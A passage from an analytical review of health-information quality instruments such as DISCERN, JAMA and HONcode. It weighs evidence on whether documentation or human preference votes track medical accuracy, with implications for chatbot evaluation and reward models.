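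Training helps raters agree, but not on every item. For *AUTODISCERN* (Kinkead, Allam and Krauthammer, 2020), two master's students spent two months learning to use the instrument before rating 269 web pages. Their agreement was adequate to high across the criteria, but the researchers dropped item 13, on quality of life, from their later work because agreement on it was too low. Sensible people can disagree about whether a remark about tiredness after treatment describes "overall quality of life".

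Raters can disagree even on items that seem factual. Kinkead and colleagues also report that the Health On the Net Foundation's three raters agreed 89% of the time on references, 80% on dates and 74% on whether claims were justified. Dates can be hard to rate because web pages often carry several, and a rater has to decide which one counts.

Güvercin, Koçak and Aytekin (2026) found a sharper disagreement in *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy*. Nine experts scored 20 answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria that the researchers had drawn from DISCERN, the HONcode, the JAMA benchmarks and other instruments. The average score for citing sources was 4.5, and one statistic showed almost no agreement on the scores themselves. Another statistic, which depends on how much the answers vary, showed moderate agreement, so the experts had some shared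 sense of which answers were better sourced but not of what a 4 or an 8 meant. They received written definitions but no practice session, which may partly explain the disagreement.

For accuracy, the problem was instead too little variation. The average score was 8.9, and 68% of the individual scores were 9 or 10. The statistic, which depends on differences between answers, was therefore low, at 0.27, even though the experts mostly gave similar marks. A panel can agree almost unanimously that answers are good and still be little help in ranking them.

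Other recent studies report much higher figures. In the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, three raters' DISCERN scores for 75 diabetes websites correlated at 0.88 to 0.92. But the raters were the researchers themselves, and their agreement doesn't guarantee that another team would give the same scores.

### Scoring by machine

Rating pages by hand is slow, so researchers began trying to automate it early. Seidman and colleagues describe one attempt that failed because too few of the websites gave the relevant details. Only 20% identified an author, 32% gave references and 35% gave a date.

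Kinkead and colleagues built AutoDiscern, a system that used a neural network trained on the students' ratings. They used a six-item short form of DISCERN, minus the item on quality of life, and reduced each score to a pass (3 to 5) or a fail (1 or 2). Their best-studied model was correct 81% of the time. The comparable figure for the students was 94%, but it measured how often each student agreed with the average of both students' ratings, including their own.

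The 81% also needs careful interpretation. On the item about benefits, the model was right 77% of the time, but a program that answered yes for every page would have done equally well, because 77% of the pages passed. The model did better on risks, where it was right 81% of the time, compared with about 64% for a constant answer. For that item, the researchers found that the model often relied on section headings containing the words "side effects". Such a heading is good evidence that a page discusses risks, but it doesn't show whether the discussion is accurate.

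Afsana and colleagues trained software on 1,720 news stories and press releases that expert reviewers from HealthNewsReview.org had already assessed. The reviewers used ten criteria, including whether a story explained costs and harms, accurately reflected the quality of the evidence and avoided exaggerating a disease. The software matched their verdicts 84% to 90% of the time, depending on the criterion. Some of these criteria require judgement about evidence, but the software could predict the verdicts from patterns in the wording without assessing the evidence.

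A large language model can attempt the task without special training. Arcot, Pondicherry and Chakraborty (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Health Information*, gave ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot the transcripts of 69 TikTok videos about irritable bowel syndrome and asked for DISCERN scores. Two physicians had already scored the videos, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.96. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the physicians' at 0.60, and Copilot's at 0.65. Overall, ChatGPT gave lower scores than the physicians did, and Copilot gave higher ones.

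For videos by people with a medical background, the correlations fell to about 0.30. Arcot and colleagues suggest that the models handle technical language poorly. That may be right, but there were only 26 such videos, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6. Copilot also gave these videos very similar scores, which tends to lower a correlation. And the physicians watched the videos, while the models had only transcripts, so the physicians could also see the presenter and any captions or diagrams.

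Srinivasan and colleagues found a weaker relationship on written pages, where the humans and the model had the same material. ChatGPT gave the 75 diabetes websites an average of 58.5 out of 80 ("good" on the researchers' scale), while the human raters gave them 42.6 ("fair"). The correlation between ChatGPT's scores and the human average was only 0.20, too low to rule out chance.

Calibration could correct ChatGPT's overly high scores, but not the low correlation. The prompt may be partly responsible. It included a web address and a request for a total score out of 80, but it didn't list the 16 items or request a score for each. The result is a reason for caution about casual use, but it doesn't show how well a current model would do if given the full handbook and asked to score one item at a time.

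### DISCERN applied to chatbot answers

Researchers now routinely use DISCERN to rate chatbot answers, although it wasn't designed for them. A leaflet's author decides what it will cover, whereas a chatbot's user sets the subject by asking a question. DISCERN's item on whether the aims are clear at the start makes little sense for a three-sentence reply.

The items on sources and dates fit chatbot answers worst. A chatbot that answers from its training usually has no list of sources to show, and the date of its reply doesn't show how old the information is. Srinivasan and colleagues asked four chatbots for a leaflet on type 2 diabetes. All four leaflets scored zero on the JAMA benchmarks, while the websites averaged 2.7 out of 4. Yet the human raters gave the leaflets and the websites almost the same average DISCERN score, 43.9 and 42.6. Charnock warned in 1998 that few leaflets would score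 well on sources or dates, because references were not yet common practice.

In the study of child mortality by Yang and colleagues, chatbots that the paediatricians rated equally accurate scored differently on these items. The median score on DISCERN's reliability section was 28 out of 40 for Bing AI and 15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the median accuracy score was 4 out of 5 for all four chatbots. Yang and colleagues found that Bing AI was the best at citing sources. Much of its lead on reliability may therefore come from searching the web and printing links, which help readers check an answer but don't necessarily mean that it is more accurate.

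The questions in that study also included "When is world prematurity day" and a request for the diagnostic code for prematurity. Neither is about choosing a treatment, so even a perfect answer would fail most of DISCERN's second section. Low scores on such questions reflect the choice of instrument more than the chatbot's performance.

The totals are hard to interpret even when the questions are suitable. Under the handbook, raters make an overall judgement, but most later studies add up the items, so a missing date counts as much as a missing risk. Ng and colleagues add up 15 items, for a maximum of 75, while Srinivasan and colleagues add up 16, for a maximum of 80. Yang and colleagues describe a median total of 34 as "generally high reliability", but 34 is poor on the scale that Srinivasan and colleagues use.

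Small differences between chatbots' scores deserve particular caution. *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) compares GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on 17 questions about knee pain. GPT-5 scored significantly lower than the others, but less than two points separated the highest and lowest medians on a scale from 16 to 80. Agreement between the raters was moderate for two of the chatbots and poor for the other two. The difference did not persist when the researchers used the median of the four raters' scores instead of the mean.

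Some researchers have tried to use DISCERN only for the kind of information it was designed to rate. *Evaluation of large language model-generated medical information on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), a study of a disease that scars the lungs, applies it only to the answers about treatment. This leaves the other answers without a DISCERN score.

*Assessing Guideline Knowledge Alignment of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2026) did not ask the chatbots for references, so it scored the items on sources by how accurate and authoritative the content was relative to a clinical guideline. These items then measure agreement with evidence instead of transparency, which is probably more useful to know about a chatbot's answer. But this scoring requires raters who know the medicine, and the totals are no longer comparable with DISCERN scores for websites.

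## Whether high-scoring health information is accurate

Researchers have tested whether well-documented and well-presented health information is more accurate by scoring the same websites twice, once with an instrument such as DISCERN and once against an independent account of the medical facts. Developers of rating tools seldom did the second scoring. *Setting the Public Agenda for Online Health Search* (Greenberg, D'Andrea and Lorence, 2004) cites two reviews of such tools, from 1998 and 2002, which concluded that few had been shown to measure quality.

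Many researchers define a page's accuracy as the share of a guideline's statements that it contains. Most of these scores therefore mix accuracy with completeness, since a short page can score badly without containing any errors.

### DISCERN and a depression guideline

The best evidence that higher-scoring health information is more accurate comes from Griffiths and Christensen (2005), in *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers*. They took 24 sites from a web directory on depression and counted how many of 20 items from an Oxford guideline each site got right. Two other health professionals then rated the sites with DISCERN, as did three consumers who had a history of depression but no professional experience of mental health. The professionals' DISCERN scores correlated with the guideline scores at 0.80, and the consumers' at 0.62.

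These figures are imprecise because they come from only 24 sites. The true correlation for the consumers could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Even if it were 0.62, DISCERN scores would account for only 38% of the variation in guideline scores (0.62 squared). Griffiths and Christensen warn that, with correlations of this size, people will misjudge some sites. They add that none of the raters had experience with DISCERN, so practised raters might do better.

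Of the DISCERN items, the professionals' scores for relevance correlated most closely with the guideline scores, at 0.88, and their scores for clear dates least closely, at 0.37. The same two items were highest and lowest for consumers, at 0.68 and 0.18. Neither correlation for dates was statistically significant. To score relevance, a rater must judge, among other things, whether the treatment recommendations are realistic or appropriate. That takes some medical knowledge, so DISCERN's most informative item depends partly on what the rater already knows.

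The raters also answered nine yes-or-no questions about each site, including whether it was attractive. The consumers' answers about attractiveness had no clear link with the guideline scores. Sites that one consumer found attractive averaged 3.9 guideline points, against 3.2 for the rest. For another consumer, the averages were 3.9 and 3.4. The third called 23 of the 24 sites attractive, too many for a useful comparison. One of the professionals tended to find sites with higher guideline scores more attractive, but the researchers ran so many comparisons that this could easily be chance.

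The average site got only 3.6 of the 20 items right, so many sites must have contained very little about treatment. Such sites score low on both the guideline and DISCERN's treatment items, so part of the correlation may come from separating informative sites from nearly empty ones. That separation is useful to a person choosing a website, but it doesn't show that DISCERN gives a correct account of a treatment a higher score than an equally detailed wrong one.

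Earlier results were mixed. Griffiths and Christensen cite three studies in which experts used DISCERN. In two, its scores tracked scientific accuracy. In the third, a German study of websites about jaw muscle and joint disorders, the researchers found "no clear relationship" between scores and accuracy.

### Documentation and dangerous herbal advice

In *Efficacy of Quality Criteria to Identify Potentially Harmful Information*, Walji, Sagaram and colleagues (2004) looked for dangerous advice rather than counting correct statements. In July 2003 they searched for "ginseng and cancer", "ginkgo and memory loss" and "St. John's wort and depression" on ten search engines. From the first pages of results, they kept the 150 different sites that gave health information on the topic. One researcher checked each site for 15 technical criteria, most of them about transparency. Two clinically trained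 reviewers, who saw the sites without names or logos, compared the content with a list of critical facts about each herb.

A quarter of the sites contained a statement that could cause physical harm if someone acted on it, such as advice to take too high a dose or to use the herb instead of conventional treatment. Almost all the sites (97%) left out vital information, and 83% named no drug interactions.

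The researchers ran 44 tests for a link between the criteria and either kind of harm. None met the significance threshold of 0.01, which they had chosen because they were running so many tests. The table gives the share of sites with a harmful statement, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Mark on the site | Harmful statement, sites with the mark | Harmful statement, sites without it |
|---|---:|---:|
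| Named author | 27% | 25% |
| Author's credentials | 18% | 26% |
| References | 26% | 25% |
| Date of creation or update | 27% | 25% |
| Clear sources | 31% | 14% |
| Copyright notice | 30% | 16% |
| Editorial review | 56% | 23% |

The two columns are almost the same for authors, references and dates. Clear sources and editorial review were each associated with more harm, and each would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05. But about two tests in 44 should pass it by chance, and only nine sites mentioned editorial review, so we can't conclude that citing sources makes a page dangerous. The association may be because longer pages have room for both more documentation and more mistakes, though the researchers did not test this.

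The study had limited power to find some links. Only five sites included all the vital information, so the tests on omissions could have detected only very large differences. Judgments about harmful statements were also somewhat unreliable, which would make a real link harder to detect. When two further reviewers independently checked 30 of the sites, they agreed on 87%, but kappa was only 0.26 because so few sites contained such statements. Even so, the study found no evidence that readers could have used these criteria to avoid dangerous pages.

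Commercial motive was no better at predicting harmful statements. They appeared on 18% of the sites that sold products and 34% of those that did not, but the difference again missed the stricter threshold. Commercial interest can still affect a site's balance, as it did on the cannabis websites that Ng and colleagues rated.

### Fever, statins, choking and other topics

Fallis and Frické checked which features of 100 web pages were associated with accurate advice on childhood fever. Pages that displayed the HONcode logo, had an organisation's domain name or carried a copyright notice were more accurate. Pages that named an author, even one with medical credentials, were no more accurate than others, and pages with advertising or no date were no less accurate.

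Such indicators can be unreliable from one topic to another. A copyright notice was a good sign on fever pages, but on herbal sites it was associated with slightly more harm, if anything. Walji and colleagues add that a site's owner can claim copyright without changing any of the health information.

In *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002) assessed 121 sites on five topics, including ankle sprain, emergency contraception and chronic lung disease. They checked whether each site gave a clear source, a date, and an indication of how strong the evidence was for each piece of information. They then measured how much of a published guideline the site covered. Sites with these features tended to cover more of the guideline, but the correlation was slight or at best moderate. One reason is that 93% of the sites described their source, so that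 feature could hardly separate good sites from bad ones. Only 24% covered more than two thirds of the guideline statements.

Two smaller studies scored credibility and content with separate checklists. Ling, de Pieri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites*, assessed the top 20 Google results about statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs. They found no significant link between credibility and accuracy scores. One not-for-profit site scored 11 out of 13 for credibility, the joint highest, but only 9 out of 40 for accuracy. The site scores give a correlation of about 0.19. With so few sites, the true correlation could be from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate link.

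None of the 20 statin sites contradicted any item on the accuracy checklist. The low scores came entirely from missing or incomplete information. Only eight sites clearly warned that people must not take statins during pregnancy, and only seven fully covered drug interactions.

In *The Credibility, Completeness and Accuracy of Information about First Aid*, Nadasan, Vancea and colleagues examined 20 Romanian websites on what to do when someone is choking. They scored each site's completeness by how many expected items it covered, and its accuracy by whether it described those items correctly. A site's credibility score, based on 14 European criteria such as naming the author and disclosing sponsors, correlated at 0.31 with completeness and −0.25 with accuracy. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Twenty sites are too few to tell whether sites with higher credibility scores cover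 more of the subject without describing it any more correctly.

### Google's AI Overviews

In the newest and by far the largest test, Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI Overviews, which a language model writes, on HealthBench questions. They also used software to check each page the summaries cited for the four JAMA benchmarks and two criteria from the HONcode. The HONcode criteria were whether a qualified person or recognised institution was responsible for the page, and whether the page presented itself as a supplement to a doctor's care, not a replacement for it.

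Summaries that drew on better-documented pages earned barely any more of the points that physicians assigned for accuracy and completeness, which suggests that documentation is a poor guide to truth. This combined score correlated at −0.05 with the JAMA benchmarks and at 0.10 with the HONcode criteria. The comparison included 2,973 summaries, so these estimates are precise, and the true correlation with the HONcode criteria is unlikely to exceed 0.13. Summary length predicted the score slightly better, with a correlation of 0.14.

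The researchers also used software to check whether the cited pages supported the summaries' statements. The software classified 47% of the statements it could check as supported. It was stricter than human coders, and correcting for that raises the estimate to 57%. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary's advice was to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages included that advice.

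Summaries with better support were no more accurate or complete, with a correlation of 0.01. Those that cited nothing earned 40.4% of the points, and those with citations earned 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini, which wrote the summaries, may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or may write an answer first and then find pages to match, but they could not tell which. Either way, a judge that gave credit for citations would not have favoured the better summaries.

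The study also shows how much an accuracy score depends on what the grader is asked to check. Some rubrics included a general criterion that the answer contain no factually incorrect information, and 93.4% of the summaries met it. Yet among summaries whose rubric named a specific error, 22.2% made one. These two groups only partly overlap, but even among the summaries that passed the general check, 28% made a named error. One such error was recommending that blood levels be monitored every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days.

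These correlations have several limitations. The JAMA and HONcode marks apply to the cited pages, not the summary, and a summary can misreport an excellent page. The researchers also averaged the marks over all the pages each summary cited, typically eight or nine, which makes summaries look more alike than their individual sources are. Both the software and GPT-4.1, which graded the summaries, made some mistakes, which tend to weaken correlations. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the summaries lost, so even the accuracy score mostly reflects omissions. The results on support and on missing citations are more directly relevant to judges, because they concern the answer and not just the pages behind it.

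### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies tested different criteria. Griffiths and Christensen found high correlations for the full DISCERN score, which includes items on relevance and treatment, whereas most of the negative results concern documentation alone. Griffiths and Christensen also found little correlation for dates, as did the studies of fever pages and herbal sites.

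The standard of accuracy also differed. A site earns guideline points by making correct statements, so sites that cover more tend to score higher. But a page that says almost nothing is unlikely to contain a harmful statement. An instrument that rewards coverage should therefore correlate well with guideline scores and poorly with the absence of harmful statements, even when applied in the same way to the same pages.

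The size of a correlation also depends on how much the sites vary. Griffiths and Christensen chose three sites at each level from 0 to 7 of Google PageRank, which measures how many other pages link to a site and how important those pages are. Their sample ran from obscure personal pages to prominent organisations, and the professionals' DISCERN scores had a standard deviation of 17.0 points. Memon, Ginsberg and colleagues (2016), in *Quality of Web-based Information for the 10 Most Common Fractures*, rated only sites from the first page of Google results, and their DISCERN scores had a standard deviation of 5.8.

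A standard formula estimates how much a narrower range would weaken a correlation r if the underlying relationship stayed the same:

r(narrow) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

where u is the narrower standard deviation divided by the wider one. Here u is 5.8/17.0, or 0.34, and a correlation of 0.80 would fall to about 0.41. The two studies covered different conditions and used different raters, so this is only an illustration. But it suggests that DISCERN could be quite good at separating a hospital's website from a hobbyist's and much less useful for choosing among the sites that people actually see first. A reward model often has to compare two fluent answers from the same chatbot, which probably differ even less.

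The raters' expertise may explain some of the remaining difference. Professionals' DISCERN scores tracked the guideline more closely than consumers' scores did, although with only 24 sites the gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, it may reflect professionals' medical knowledge rather than more careful use of the written rules. A psychiatrist who knows that a recommendation is wrong can mark the page down under relevance, balance or the overall rating. An LLM judge might do the same if it has good medical knowledge, but otherwise it would have to rely on what the page looks like.

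### When two instruments agree

Many studies check an instrument only against another instrument, not against the medical facts. Wilhelm, Handley and colleagues (2022), in *The Quality of Internet Websites for People Experiencing Psychosis*, rated 25 websites with DISCERN and with their own checklist. The two totals correlated at 0.85, and nine of the top ten sites were the same on both.

The correlation between the total scores shows that the two instruments ranked the sites similarly, but not that the ranking followed accuracy. Both instruments give credit for sources, dates and clear aims. The same people applied both to every site, so a good overall impression could have raised both scores. The checklist includes 29 items on the breadth and accuracy of information about psychosis, so some of the agreement may well reflect sound content. But its total also includes items on navigation,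 design and disclosure, and no separate raters checked the facts.

For example, adding dated references to Answer B would raise both its DISCERN and JAMA scores without supplying the missing warning. Across many pages, additions like these would make scores on the two instruments correlate.

The mathematics of correlation allows a great deal of room here. Suppose that instruments X and Y correlate with each other at r(XY), and that X correlates with accuracy at r(XA). The correlation between Y and accuracy must then lie within

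r(XY) × r(XA) ± √[(1 − r(XY)²) × (1 − r(XA)²)].

Even if measure Y correlates strongly with measure X, Y needs its own comparison with the facts. If the two correlate at 0.85 and X has no correlation with accuracy, Y's correlation with accuracy can be anything from −0.53 to 0.53. If X correlates with accuracy at 0.62, as DISCERN scores did when consumers rated depression sites, Y's correlation can still be anything from 0.11 to 0.94.

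Memon and colleagues found that fracture websites with the HONcode seal averaged 52.0 on DISCERN, while those without it averaged 48.8. They concluded that patients who want better information should choose certified sites. But the difference is only about three points on a scale from 15 to 75, and they did not check whether either group of sites gave correct advice.

The same caution applies to preference-trained judges. Two reward models trained on similar votes could agree closely because both learned to favour long, well-organised answers.

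### Which criteria carry information about accuracy

A visible date is the least useful sign of accuracy. No study here found a clear link between the two, perhaps because a date shows when someone edited a page, not whether that person knew the subject. When consumers rated depression sites, attractiveness was no better a sign of accuracy.

Evidence is mixed on whether health websites that name their authors and cite references are more accurate. Walji and colleagues cite an earlier study of websites about St John's wort in which references were associated with accuracy. They found no such association in their own sample, although a third of it came from a search for the same herb. A criterion that predicts accuracy in one sample but not in another is a poor basis for a reward.

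Signs that an institution is behind a page seem more informative. Among the depression sites, those with an editorial board averaged 7.7 guideline points and those without one averaged 2.2. Sites that involved a health professional averaged 7.2, against 1.4 for the others. Sites with a privacy policy also did much better, averaging 6.4 against 1.9. A privacy policy doesn't improve medical content, so the difference is probably because well-resourced organisations both write better content and publish privacy policies. Griffiths and Christensen say they had too few sites to separate these effects.

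Fever pages with the HONcode seal tended to be more accurate than those without it. Statin sites with the seal had an average accuracy score of 16, compared with 13.25 for those without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Such signals are useful only while they remain tied to the organisations that produce them, and a chatbot can add a line about medical review without having an editorial board.

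Criteria about content are harder to meet without medical substance, and the high correlation for relevance suggests that they are informative, at least when the rater knows the field. Checking for coverage of benefits, risks and alternatives probably also helps to identify the more complete pages, but it does not reveal every dangerous gap. Nadasan and colleagues found that their 20 choking websites averaged 8.56 out of 10 for the accuracy of what they covered, yet 19 of them left out the first step in the guidelines the researchers used, five firm blows between the shoulder blades. A rater who asked only whether a page described first aid for choking would have passed nearly all of them. To identify the one page that included back blows, the rater would have had to ask about them specifically.

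## Whether people prefer accurate health advice

The manner view assumes that people who compare health answers often choose the more pleasing one. How often they do depends on how many notice an error or omission and how the others decide.

### How many raters have to notice the error

A small model illustrates how these two quantities interact. Its numbers are invented. Suppose a share q of raters notice that Answer B lacks the warning about sertraline, and all of them choose Answer A. The rest go by manner and choose the more reassuring Answer B with probability m. Answer A's share of the vote is then

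q + (1 − q)(1 − m) = 1 − m + qm.

Answer A wins only if its share is above one half, which requires

q > (m − 0.5) / m.

| Chance that a rater who misses the omission picks B (m) | Share of raters who must notice it for A to win (q) |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | more than 0% |
| 60% | more than 16.7% |
| 80% | more than 37.5% |
| 90% | more than 44.4% |
| 100% | more than 50% |

If 80% of raters miss the problem (m) and 30% of those raters choose Answer A anyway (q), Answer A loses with 44% of the vote. A reward model fitted to those votes would give Answer B a reward about 0.24 higher, although every rater who saw the problem voted for Answer A. If the majority verdict of three independent raters were used instead, Answer A would win only 41% of the time.

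The threshold is never above one half, so the accurate answer always wins if most raters notice the error and act on it. But some raters may notice the error and still prefer the comforting answer. If half the raters notice and m is 80%, Answer A should win by 60 to 40. If a fifth of those who notice choose Answer B anyway, the vote is tied.

The value of q also varies between errors. Suppose 90% of raters notice a blatant error and 10% notice a subtle one, with m still at 80%. The accurate answer gets 92% of the vote in the first case and 28% in the second. The average is 60%, so a researcher could truthfully report that people prefer accurate answers, even though most raters chose the inaccurate answer when the error was subtle. A missing drug interaction is probably closer to the subtle case.

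Researchers could estimate m by offering people two equally accurate answers in different tones, and q by asking people to find a planted error. Most experiments on health advice instead collect overall ratings or rankings, which reflect both m and q without separating them.

### What lay readers look for

*Consumer Evaluation of the Quality of Online Health Information* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 37 studies in which members of the public described how they judge health information on the internet. The most widely mentioned criteria were trustworthiness, expertise and objectivity. This counts against a crude version of the manner view, in which people don't care whether advice is right.

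But people have to infer these qualities from things they can see. Sun and colleagues counted 165 such indicators. The most common were who owned or sponsored the site, whether several sources agreed, how the text was written, whether there were advertisements, who the author was, and how the interface looked. The studies were mostly small, with a median of 21 participants, and they recorded what people say they do, which may differ from what they do.

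A blind comparison of two chatbot answers removes most of these indicators, because neither answer has a sponsor, an author or advertisements. A rater can still check whether other sources agree, but that takes time. The rater can always see the writing and layout, but these are poor guides to quality. On the depression websites, consumers' opinions of a site's attractiveness had no clear link with its quality.

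*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on lay trust in chatbots' medical advice. People without medical expertise rated doctors' answers and AI answers, which physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy. The preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives the average ratings on a five-point scale.

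| Source of the answer | Trustworthiness | Completeness and satisfaction |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 3.55 |

People trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers. They rated the inaccurate AI answers slightly higher than the doctors', but that difference could be due to chance.

Accuracy seems to have increased trust slightly. The accurate AI answers scored 0.20 points higher on trust than the inaccurate ones, a difference of only about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an accurate AI answer would beat one of an inaccurate AI answer about 56% of the time. Such a weak preference could easily be reversed if the inaccurate answer were also kinder. However, people rated these answers rather than comparing them directly.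 They might do better with pairs, because seeing two answers contradict each other is a clue that one of them is wrong.

### What physicians prefer

Physician raters should raise q because they are more likely to notice a medical error. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with replies that verified physicians had posted on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer 79% of the time. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, attribute the result largely to empathy and tone, although they mistakenly describe the raters as forum users.

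Length is another possible explanation. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, because the physicians were volunteers typing quick replies. The raters may have rewarded the appearance of effort, but they may also have rewarded completeness, since a longer answer has more room for a warning the patient needs. A preference for length is therefore sometimes justified, but the comparison can't show how much of it was justified here.

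A more recent survey, Blankson (2026), *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, used answers from the same forum. In it, 52 physicians, about half of them in North America, ranked answers from GPT-4.0, Meta AI and a verified physician. GPT-4.0 beat the physician in 78% of 150 comparisons. The instructions asked which answer most appropriately addressed the question and added that there was "no right or wrong order". Nobody independently checked the answers' accuracy, so the survey doesn't establish whether the physicians preferred the more accurate ones. GPT-4.0 beat Meta AI only 57% of the time. That comparison is closer to the ones used to train reward models, which usually involve two machine-written answers.

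Physicians may also judge length differently when they are responsible for the answer. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors edited chatbot drafts before replying to patients. They generally found the drafts well written, complete and accurate, but complained that they often used several paragraphs where one or two sentences would do, which could confuse patients. The doctors made the text shorter and more direct, but also more conversational and reassuring, so lay people are not the only ones who like reassurance.

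*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of clinicians' preferences. On its website, clinicians ask their own questions, see answers from two randomly chosen models, and vote for one answer, a tie or neither. By November 2025 they had cast 1,571 votes, but they gave a reason for only 153. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned presentation and clarity.

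If both answers are accurate, a clinician has to choose between them for some other reason, so these figures don't mean that clinicians think detail matters more than accuracy. In some comments, experts also caught serious errors, including an invented reference and a misread brain-tissue slide.

The winning answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the losers. Once Wu and colleagues allowed for formatting and for which model wrote the answer, length no longer clearly predicted the winner, but bold text did. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had about 1.9 times the odds of winning. Wu and colleagues emphasise that adjusting for style hardly changed the ranking of the models. That is reassuring for people who use the site to choose a model, but less so for anyone training a reward model on the votes, because training uses the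 individual choices, which bold text appears to have influenced.

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated answers to 25 real clinical dilemmas, first knowing that the answers came from a language model, then without knowing whether a model or a person had written them. Their median satisfaction was about the same in both stages, so knowing that an answer came from AI doesn't seem to have swayed them much. Their satisfaction also did not correlate with whether the cited literature was accurate or relevant, even though physicians are well placed to check citations. The researchers did not measure the clinical accuracy of the answers, and an answer can give sound advice with a poor reference.

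### Where patients and clinicians disagree

It matters more which group supplies the preferences if lay people and physicians rate the same answers differently. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups' ratings of answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from r/AskDocs. Five physicians found clear differences between the models, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm, while ten lay people rated all three about equally well.

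Part of the difference may arise because the two groups rated different qualities. The physicians rated accuracy and harm, while the lay people rated how easy the answers were to understand, how actionable they were and how much they trusted them. Lay people placed more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians considered more accurate. But the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand, so a rater who rewarded ease of reading would have tended to favour the less accurate and complete ones. These patterns are only suggestive because there were just ten lay raters, mostly young and well educated.

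*Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, 2026) found a similar gap. GPT-4o mini summarised the medical notes of 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit. Ten parents of other children with heart conditions gave the summaries average scores of 3.25 to 3.36 out of 4 on three questions about helpfulness. Eight paediatric cardiologists gave them an average of 2.97 for how helpful they would be to a family. Parents found some summaries very helpful even though clinicians had rated them as unhelpful.

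Han concludes that clinicians alone may underestimate how much such summaries help families, and parents are surely better judges of what helps a parent. But a summary can be helpful and still be incomplete. The cardiologists rated the summaries 3.04 out of 4 for including all the key information. Parents could compare the summaries with the original note, but it was written for professionals, so they would have found it hard to recognise that a missing detail was important.

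Barone and colleagues report a much wider split between experts' and patients' ratings. They asked several models to answer patients' questions from an online consultation service, then asked again with an "empathy prompt". Under this prompt, experts' accuracy scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 5.0 to 1.5 out of 5, while patients' trust rose from 4.65 to 4.75. GPT-5's accuracy score fell from 4.5 to 3.5, while trust rose from 4.70 to 4.85. On a second set of questions, drawn from official health websites, Claude's accuracy score fell only from 5.0 to 4.5.

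The expert scores are weak evidence. Several have an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 2.83, which on a five-point scale is possible only with two ratings, a 1 and a 5. The experts therefore appear to have been two people who sometimes disagreed completely. The prompt's name is also misleading, because its instructions are to use short sentences and common words, with no mention of feelings. If accuracy did fall, simplification is the more likely cause. The patients' ratings are more informative. Their trust stayed near the top of the scale whatever the experts thought of the medicine.

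### When preference can follow accuracy

Defenders of preference data can reply that these failures come from the conditions under which people choose. A rater with medical expertise, time to read, or a reliable reference is more likely to notice an error, and should then prefer accurate advice more often.

The evidence on expertise is fairly good. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. Each person saw twelve images with advice from an AI system, which was correct for ten of them. When a language model explained the advice, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the advice was right and fell by 21.1 points where it was wrong. When the system gave only its confidence, the effects were smaller, a gain of 8.6 points and a loss of 14.6. The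 explanations made people more likely to follow the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

The 153 primary care physicians in the same project mostly resisted the wrong advice, but their results aren't directly comparable with the lay people's because they had a different and harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Medical students also did the physicians' task and deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia DBMI, the university department where Xu works. This suggests that clinical experience provides some protection. Xu's explanation is that an expert can check the AI's reasoning against existing knowledge, while a less experienced person may treat the reasoning itself as evidence.

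The protection was weaker when people saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Both physicians and lay people then did worse if the suggestion was wrong. Raters of chatbot answers normally work in this order, since they read the answers first and may never write down what they would have advised. They could instead be asked, before seeing any answers, to note the two or three points that a safe answer must contain. This would take little extra effort and might raise q, but Xu and colleagues tested diagnosis, not preference votes, so this is a guess.

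Wu and colleagues report that even clinicians, on MedArena, took a median of only 55 seconds to evaluate a pair of answers. Two answers of typical length total roughly 1,400 words, which would take nearly six minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so most of the clinicians must have skimmed. Skimming may be enough if they know which fact to look for, but it makes an omission near the end of a long answer easy to miss. According to Wu and colleagues, most users of LM Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, are lay people who typically spend only a few seconds on an evaluation.

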